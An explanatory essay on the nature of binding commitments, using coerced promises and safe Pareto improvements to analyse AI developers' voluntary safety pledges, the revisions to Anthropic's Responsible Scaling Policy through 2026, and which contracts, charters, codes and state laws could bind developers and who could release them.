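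Innocent people may also rely on a coerced promise. Suppose Arnold threatens Bill until he promises to help Charlie move house, and Charlie doesn't know about the threat. Chwang thinks that the promise itself gives Bill no reason to help, but that Charlie's reliance on him does. So a commitment that fails the consent rule can still give someone a legitimate expectation.

Promises made in hard circumstances are different from promises made under threat. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar may have to promise to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for orange juice today. Chwang says this promise creates an obligation, because the shopkeeper didn't coerce her.

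Telling a threat from an offer is harder. Chwang's rough test is that people welcome inducements and don't welcome coercion. For example, you may be pleased when an employer offers you a contract, but you would rather not meet a mugger with a gun. The test fails when a mortgage lender writes that it will repossess your house unless you pay. The letter is unwelcome, but the lender isn't coercing you in the way the mugger is.

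A commenter on Samin's post proposes a different test, under which a "threat" isn't really a threat if carrying it out leaves the party no worse off than never having made it. The lender would repossess the house to get its money back, whether or not the letter frightened you. This fits Schelling's view that a threat is to do something the party would rather not do when the time comes. But suppose a mugger would be just as happy to shoot his victim and search her pockets. Shooting her would leave him no worse off, so by this test he isn't threatening her either.

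Unlike the mugger, who has no right to shoot anybody, the lender has a right to the house if you don't pay. If that difference is what separates threats from offers, we can't use the consent rule to judge whose agreement is free until we know what each party is entitled to.

Power complicates agreement even when nobody has made a threat. *Consent across power differentials* asks how someone with enormous power over another person could respect that person's autonomy, even with good intentions. A tenant with nowhere else to go may agree to her landlord's new rules just to avoid upsetting him, and he might sincerely believe she is happy with them.

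### Rules that ask for less

A weaker rule would require only that the addressee not reject the commitment. This helps when addressees are content but silent, because the commitment can still count. But people rarely stay silent about a commitment that hurts them, so the two rules give nearly the same results for threats and ultimatums. For example, the invader can object to the islanders' defences as easily as he can withhold consent.

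Another possibility is to require consent only for commitments that burden the addressee, as the law of treaties does for new legal duties. But strategic commitments usually impose no duties, and instead hurt addressees by changing what those addressees can expect to get. So the rule needs a baseline for judging whether an addressee is worse off.

Whether the islanders' defences are a burden on the invader depends on the baseline. They are if the baseline is what would have happened without the commitment, because he would then have had the island. The baseline used in the table is instead what the addressee is entitled to. The invader had no right to the island, so on this baseline the defences are not a burden on him.

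| Commitment | Consent rule | Non-rejection rule | Burden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer will keep $9 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the responder objects | Doesn't count if the responder is entitled to more than $1 |
| The islanders will fight | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the invader objects | Counts |
| The aunt will pay the fees | Counts when the niece accepts | Counts when the niece has had a chance to refuse | Counts unless the niece refuses |
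| The carpenter will mend the school roof | Counts when the new head accepts | Counts when the new head has had a chance to refuse | Counts unless the new head refuses |

The burden rule gives the most sensible answers about the island, the fees and the roof. It is less helpful about the $10, because it doesn't determine whether the responder is entitled to half. Both farmers could accept the rule and still disagree about the well.

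### Changes nobody would object to

A commitment that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call it a *safe Pareto improvement* if this is certain however the parties would otherwise have played. People can welcome such a commitment without first agreeing about what is fair or estimating how the bargaining would have gone.

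Suppose two sisters both claim a field and leave the dispute to their lawyers. If both lawyers insist on the whole field, the case goes to court and costs each sister more than the field is worth. The sisters could tell the lawyers to negotiate as they otherwise would, but to toss a coin for the field instead of going to court. Nothing changes if the lawyers would have settled, and if they would have gone to court, even the sister who loses the toss is better off. But the lawyers might become more stubborn once they no longer fear court, so the sisters have to bind them to negotiate as before.

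Both sisters have to take part in this, but sometimes one party can make such a change alone. Suppose a racketeer threatens to smash a shopkeeper's £500 window unless he is paid £100, and the shopkeeper pays 70% of the time. The shopkeeper could commit to treating a threat to an old £5 crate exactly as he would treat a threat to the window. The racketeer would be as likely to get his money as before, so if the crate is as easy to smash, he loses nothing by threatening it instead. The shopkeeper's average loss falls from £220 to £71.50.

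The shopkeeper needs a real commitment, because once threatened he would rather lose a £5 crate than pay £100. He doesn't need the racketeer's consent, and the racketeer has no reason to withhold it. But if the police take smashed crates less seriously than smashed windows, threats become more attractive to the racketeer, and the shopkeeper may receive more of them. The change also leaves the racket in place, since it only makes the shopkeeper better off than he would have been under the same threats.

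"Nobody worse off" covers only the parties that someone thought to include. The sisters' lawyers, for example, lose their court fees.

A party that commits itself in a hurry may rule out improvements it would have welcomed later. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats this as a danger for artificial agents, but also warns that trying to prevent it could delay the commitments that make such improvements possible. The shopkeeper, for instance, has to announce his policy about the crate before the racketeer arrives.

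## What have AI developers committed to, and who can release them?

AI developers have made most of their safety commitments to the public, or to governments that set up no way of enforcing them. The best-known early ones are the eight that the White House obtained from leading companies in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed up that July. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

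Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to red-team new models, which means attacking them to find dangers, and to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to guard the *weights* of unreleased models. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Other commitments include labelling AI-generated pictures and reporting publicly on what new models can and can't do.

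The White House asked for these commitments and announced them, so they were addressed to a party that accepted them. It is less clear who could release the companies, because the text contains no procedure for doing so. The companies state only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues, and someone who intends to do something is normally free to reconsider.

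Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first seven companies made commitments about models more powerful than any then available. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, which also covers companies that are behind their rivals. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

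### Scoring sixteen companies

To find out whether the companies had done what they said, Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

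These figures measure what the companies disclosed, which may be quite different from what they did. A company could guard its weights well and score zero because it didn't describe its defences, and it might have good reasons not to. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing reports. Some of the companies also develop few models and so have little to guard. High scores are hard to interpret too, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

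Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor them, and some, such as the commitment to "empower" trust and safety teams, are so vague that it is hard to say what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it. Without some such reporting, even an addressee who accepted a commitment can't tell whether the company has broken it.

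### Commitments with a condition

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky described a more specific kind of undertaking, the *if-then commitment*. He had helped develop the idea the year before and later joined Anthropic. The basic form is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations aren't ready, the developer delays its work until they are.

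Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If a model would give this person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably denies such help to a determined user. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

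People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a commitment like this. Those who expect dangerous models next year think it will soon require strong safeguards, while those who never expect them think it will require little more than testing.

A developer that commits to pause when its own model becomes dangerous gives its competitors no reason to do the same, and they may use the pause to overtake it. The conditional commitment that solves the prisoner's dilemma does provide such a reason, because Row commits to cooperate if Column makes the same commitment.

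Karnofsky's answer was an *escape clause*, a stated condition under which the developer may stop complying. His sample condition was that an actor ignoring the commitments "is close to building more capable models than ours". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had suggested a more demanding version in 2023. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

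Under both versions, the developer itself decides whether the condition holds. Deciding that it does is much more embarrassing under METR's version, so a developer is less likely to use the clause just for convenience.

By mid-2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published frameworks of roughly this kind. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind left itself more room, saying that if its safeguards weren't ready in time, it would either stop or "implement additional protocols", such as better early-warning tests. All three companies presented their frameworks as early versions that they expected to revise.

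Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, went further at a summit in Seoul the same year by agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. That sentence contains no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", so a company that finds a threshold inconvenient may be able to change it.

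### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was the first company to publish such a framework. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it was "making a public commitment". The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic became able to build models that its safeguards were not ready for, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

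Anthropic expected the stricter safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints". The phrase could mean that the company was obliged to follow the safeguards, or only that they would limit what it could do.

In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic also addressed the argument that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It wrote that the existence of such models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk, and said its reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom."

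Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, summarised the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the same words.

The first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) each had an exception. Williams and Freund quote both in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any other developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but would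 put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, called this the biggest change. The amended *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, calls itself a "voluntary framework". It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

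Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the speed of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that *every* competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

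| Policy | If adequate safeguards aren't ready | How competitors affect this |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | Anthropic pauses | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| **October 2024** | Anthropic pauses | It might lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| **February 2026** | Anthropic has no general duty to pause | It must delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors are careful |

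Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and two competitors, one careful and one careless, have similar models. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have to pause unless the careless company had created an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 policy, it could use the escape clause to go ahead, but it would have to press the government to act. Under the 2026 policy, neither condition for a delay would hold, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and one of its competitors is careless.

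One careless competitor is therefore enough to free Anthropic from having to hold back its models until it matches the careful one. Anthropic must still make a significant effort to do as well as the careful company if it has strong evidence that the company has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. A competitor can also free Anthropic from the other delay by catching up, because that delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In both cases another company's actions end Anthropic's duty to delay, and the people whom the delay would protect have no say.

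Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position has also changed. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because that uncertainty used to favour a pause and now favours going ahead.

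Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and took on new duties to publish, including a Risk Report every three to six months. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must explain how its own models and safeguards compare with theirs. It also publishes goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but describes them as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund were unhappy about the new policy at first, but came to view it more favourably, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

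### Who can change the policy?

Anthropic can amend the policy without the agreement of anyone outside its governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board can approve them only "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company but can't block an amendment.

Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect. This is a duty to give notice, like Paula's duty to tell John before she ends their agreement, but the notice needn't give anyone time to prepare. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of a particular clause might not learn of its removal until the day the removal takes effect.

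Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of changes to the policy that in 2024 it completed a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. This may well be right. But Anthropic could make the change itself, whereas a borrower who pays late normally needs the lender's agreement to extend the loan.

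Anthropic amended the policy four times between February and July 2026, and some of the amendments limited its freedom. Since April it has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, and the Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report. The board and the Trust must both approve any Risk Report in which the dangers already posed by other companies' models are a major factor in the decision to go ahead.

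In these cases Anthropic needs someone else's consent. But the Trust's veto over reviewers depends on a clause that the board could remove after consulting the Trust.

Other amendments gave Anthropic more discretion. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the full Risk Reports, and now requires that at least 200 do, because it wanted to keep the most sensitive information within a smaller group. The change is modest, but it did not require the consent of the staff who lost access.

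### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of version 3.0 say that Anthropic had promised to pause. One recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to account. He says none of them said that the policy applied only if other companies adopted similar ones. Another says that people relied on the pledge when making career decisions.

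In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. His commitment worked because he couldn't free himself and the crew wouldn't release him. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could release the company from its policy without anyone else's agreement. Some critics conclude that the policy was never a commitment, because the company could change its pledge to pause whenever it liked.

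This is Hobbes's argument about the sovereign. G. A. Cohen replied that a rule can bind the party that made it until that party repeals it, and his reply applies here too. While the old policy was in force, Anthropic would have broken its word by going ahead without the required safeguards. But the critics mainly object that Anthropic repealed a rule it had led people to expect it would keep.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thought of the first version as a prototype. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was irrevocably binding itself to the policy, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it.

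Another defender had said that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He says that critics misread him, and that he was describing the policy as it then stood, not claiming that it would never change.

The wording of the first version partly supports both sides. Anthropic said the framework would "evolve over time", so nobody could reasonably expect every clause to survive. But it described the updates as defining higher safety levels and making "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures as we learn more". Readers could fairly conclude that Anthropic might change *which* safeguards it required before going ahead. Dropping the commitment to pause on the grounds that competitors might not is harder to describe as a course correction, especially since Anthropic had rejected other companies' dangerous models as an excuse in the first version.

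The escape clause doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic did not use it. The company rewrote the policy to prepare for a situation that it said "has not yet arisen", in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. He decided against it, partly because staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, and partly because changing the policy at the last moment could send a worse signal to other companies.

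Even if Anthropic did make a promise, it is unclear to whom. A promise may need acceptance, and many of the people addressed by a public statement never replied to it. Roth suspects that politicians' promises to voters create no obligation to them if the voters haven't accepted, and the same might be true of a company's promises to the public. The strongest complaints would come from people who asked Anthropic's staff about the policy, received a clear assurance and acted on it. On Scanlon's account, such an assurance can create an obligation even if the recipient never says "I accept".

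An employee's assurance doesn't necessarily commit the company. In international law, only people with authority to speak for a state can bind it by a declaration, and someone who received an assurance from a researcher would likewise want to know whether the researcher could speak for the board. If not, the obligation might be the researcher's alone. He could then owe the listener an apology if the company changed course, even though he had no power to prevent it.

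### Would pausing alone have helped?

Defenders also argue that the old commitment was a bad one. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work without such evidence might persuade nobody and be accused of crying wolf.

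He adds that the old policy put pressure on the people who assessed the risks, because Anthropic might have to pause, possibly for years, if they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure to find that models fell short, and the commitment gave the company a reason not to look too hard for evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

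Williams and Freund consider three options that Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would put it behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option, and say they had already thought a pause unlikely.

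They also see a drawback to dropping the commitment, which made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which a company concludes that the danger is unacceptable, then defends going ahead, won't have the same effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

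The defenders' reasons for the change bear on whether it was wise. They might show that Anthropic was justified in breaking its promise, or that it shouldn't have made the promise, but they can't show that it never made one. If Agnes's car breaks down, she may be right to stay at home, but Sam can still say that she promised to come.

The claim that pausing alone achieves little also seems to support a conditional commitment, in which a developer, like Row, binds itself to pause if its competitors commit to the same. Karnofsky doubts that this would work at present, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. He therefore denies that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma, Column also takes advantage of Row if Row cooperates unconditionally. A conditional offer might attract those companies, but only if they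 would prefer a pause by everyone to a race.

The 2026 policy contains a limited version of such an offer. Anthropic will match the safety measures of competitors with highly capable models if all of them are careful, and will delay its own models if necessary. This gives a competitor that wants Anthropic to be careful some reason to be careful itself and to make that easy to see. If a third company refuses, the competitor can no longer count on Anthropic to delay, but only to try to match better safeguards that Anthropic can afford.

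Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have bound itself more firmly without waiting for anyone else. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have forced it to fall behind. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

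### Outside evaluators and a White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that he proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment to evaluators.

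A company can make this pledge alone, but to carry it out, it needs someone who agrees to be the evaluator. Evaluators may also be able to insist on terms, such as the freedom to publish what they find. This gives them some control over the commitment, although it is supposed to protect the public, not the evaluators.

Altman's pledge responded to Anthropic's, but the two are separate commitments. Neither company needed the other's permission to make its pledge, and neither has clearly given the other the power to release it from that pledge. Because Altman pledged to match Anthropic, OpenAI could give its evaluators less access if Anthropic did, and say that it was still keeping its word.

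On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. The 2023 commitments had no such overseer.

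The president accepted the companies' commitments about as clearly as possible by signing the same document. Yet the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". If he is right, the companies owe it to someone to keep their commitments. If they owe it to the government, he or a later president could presumably release them, whatever the rest of the public thought.

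## Which arrangements would bind an AI developer, and whose consent does each need?

If a developer can rewrite its safety policy alone, the policy binds it only until the developer changes its mind. To bind itself more firmly, the developer has to give someone else power over it, such as the power to sue it or dismiss its directors. That person also needs a reason to use the power.

### Contracts with evaluators

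Suppose a developer signs a contract with an outside evaluator. The evaluator promises to test each new model for a month, and the developer promises not to release the model until the evaluator has published the results. Only the two of them have to agree, and a court can enforce the contract because each has promised something in return.

The developer and the evaluator can also cancel their contract together, as could the firm and the bank that made a contract about a price war. The evaluator may hope for more work from the developer, so it has a reason to agree if the developer asks to skip the tests once. If the developer releases a model early without asking, the evaluator can sue. But courts normally award compensation for a loss, and the evaluator may have lost little more than its fee. The contract could set a much larger sum in advance, but English and American courts refuse to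 enforce such a clause if the sum is out of all proportion to what the evaluator had at stake.

A large customer might be a better partner. A group of hospitals that uses the developer's models to handle patients' records could insist on the same tests. It would have a lot to lose if an untested model leaked the records, so it would be reluctant to let the developer skip the tests. But it has no special reason to insist on tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

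### Charters and trustees

A developer can also put a safety rule in its charter, the legal document that sets up the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, changing the charter normally takes a proposal from the board and a majority vote of the shareholders. The charter can require a larger majority, or give one class of shares a veto. So a company could give a safety organisation a single share whose only power is to block changes to the safety rule. The organisation would have to accept the share, but the company would not need the public's consent.

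Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, but they can't make the directors' decisions for them. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Public officials can sometimes refuse to let a company change its structure. A charity controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object only after the company made commitments about safety and the charity's control.

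A more drastic idea is to make breaking the rule ruinous for the company's owners. For example, a developer that has promised not to race ahead of its competitors could give a well-known critic of such races shares worth 90% of the company. The critic couldn't vote or sell the shares unless the company took the lead. The other owners would face an enormous penalty if the company broke its promise, but the critic would make billions. He might therefore persuade himself that racing was justified this time, or agree with the board beforehand on how to share the gains.

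### Agreements between competitors

Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress, which no company can do alone. Every developer that takes part in such an agreement has to accept it, and together they can usually end it. Each may prefer to stay out if the others will go ahead with the agreement anyway, as with the ten players who could each pay for a shared benefit.

The agreement might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. Developers could probably agree legally on how to test their models, but a court might treat an agreement to delay better models as competitors restricting supply.

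Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court held that judges could not excuse such a ban on the grounds that competition itself was dangerous, and that any exception was a matter for Congress.

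Separate conditional commitments might still raise problems under competition law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had explained on a call with investors how the company would raise its prices if its only rival stopped undercutting it. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival hadn't accepted. A developer's public offer to slow down if its competitors do takes much the same form, although the developer has better motives.

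Antitrust laws protect customers, who have no say in what competitors agree among themselves. Developers may still campaign together for a law that slows them all down, and Congress could exempt a safety agreement from the Sherman Act.

### Signing a code

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that outside experts had drafted. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

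OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies can choose whether to use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act binds them either way, so Meta still has to comply and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it takes commitments under the code into account when setting the fine. A company that left the code would have the same duties under the Act but would lose a convenient way to show that it meets them.

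### When a company's own policy becomes law

A statute needs the legislature's agreement, but not that of the companies it binds. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, still leaves companies to write many of the rules themselves. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on developers that earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

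Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and "comply with" it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas before the law it would mainly have faced embarrassment.

The developer can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So it has to follow its policy while the policy stands, which is all that G. A. Cohen claimed about a rule that a person makes for himself. Paula had to tell John before she ended their agreement, but a Californian developer can apparently change its framework before it publishes the change.

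SB 53 also leaves the level of safety to the developer. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, but the developer chooses those thresholds. This gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

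A voluntary policy may still have some legal effect, because SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claims to follow a voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could be breaking the law. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so people endangered by a breach can't enforce the framework themselves. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report breaches to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own protocols. The final version requires developers only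 to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how involved those assessors were.

California's law requires developers to publish a report on each new model, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to report directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Publishing lets anyone check what a company has disclosed, though companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

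The penalties are small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and the company wouldn't delay a valuable model just to avoid it. It might worry more about being sued by the state.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and large developers must publish frameworks and follow them from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the Act also lets a new state office make rules. The details of a developer's duties could therefore change without the developer's consent.

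Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress could release developers from all of these duties, because federal law can override state law. It had not done so by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since called for a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one.

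Lawmakers also disagree about a proposal to override state laws for three years. A Utah legislator objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November California recommended legislation with safety and security standards for developers. Such a law could let the state rather than the company decide how safe a model has to be.

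| Arrangement | Who must agree at the start | Who can release the developer | What happens if the developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract with an evaluator** | The developer and the evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator can sue, but may have lost little |
| **Charter provision** | The founders, or the board and shareholders | The board and shareholders, unless someone else has a veto | Shareholders may be able to sue |
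| **Trust with board powers** | The company and the trustees | The directors can change the policy, and shareholders may be able to change the trust | The trustees can replace directors |
| **Agreement among developers** | Every developer that takes part | The other developers | The others can sue or stop complying, if the agreement is legal |
| **EU code of practice** | Each developer that signs, though the AI Act binds the others too | The developer can leave the code, but only EU lawmakers can end its duties under the Act | The Commission can fine it if it has also broken the Act |
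| **Statute like SB 53** | The legislature and the governor | The developer can revise its own framework, but only lawmakers can end the duty to follow one | The attorney general can seek a penalty |

### Should companies be free to refuse?

A statute can impose sanctions on every company, or only on those that agreed to a safety commitment and then broke it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two using an evolutionary model.

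Two firms race to develop a technology, which takes about 100 steps. In each round, a firm can work safely, which costs it 1, or unsafely, which is free and faster. The firms share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. A firm that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and leads to disaster half the time, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round.

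| | Second firm is safe | Second firm is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm is safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 76.2 |
| **First firm is unsafe** | 76.2, 0.6 | 38.5, 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which working safely counts as cooperating.

If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, two unsafe firms do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner. Above about 78%, firms tend to choose safety without regulation. Regulation is needed only between these levels, but a regulator may not know how large the risk is until it is too late.

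Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 firms that tend to copy the more successful ones. Before a race, two firms can commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then works unsafely, the other can slow it down, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. In another version, an outside institution slows the unsafe firm instead. Firms that openly refuse to commit face no sanction.

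In the main version of the model, a firm that is willing to commit works unsafely if the other refuses, much as Row defects unless Column makes the same commitment. At a 50% risk, a firm that refuses can therefore expect 38.5 per round, instead of the 76.2 it would get if the other worked safely.

Voluntary commitments do better in two situations than a system that punishes all unsafe work, whether or not the firm has agreed to anything. The first is when the risk is low and punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher. Punishing everyone then makes firms too cautious by the model's standard, while voluntary commitments let them refuse to commit and go faster. The second is when the risk is 60% and punishment hurts the punisher as much as the target. Voluntary commitments then lead to less unsafe work. At risks of 75% and 90%, most firms end up working safely under both systems.

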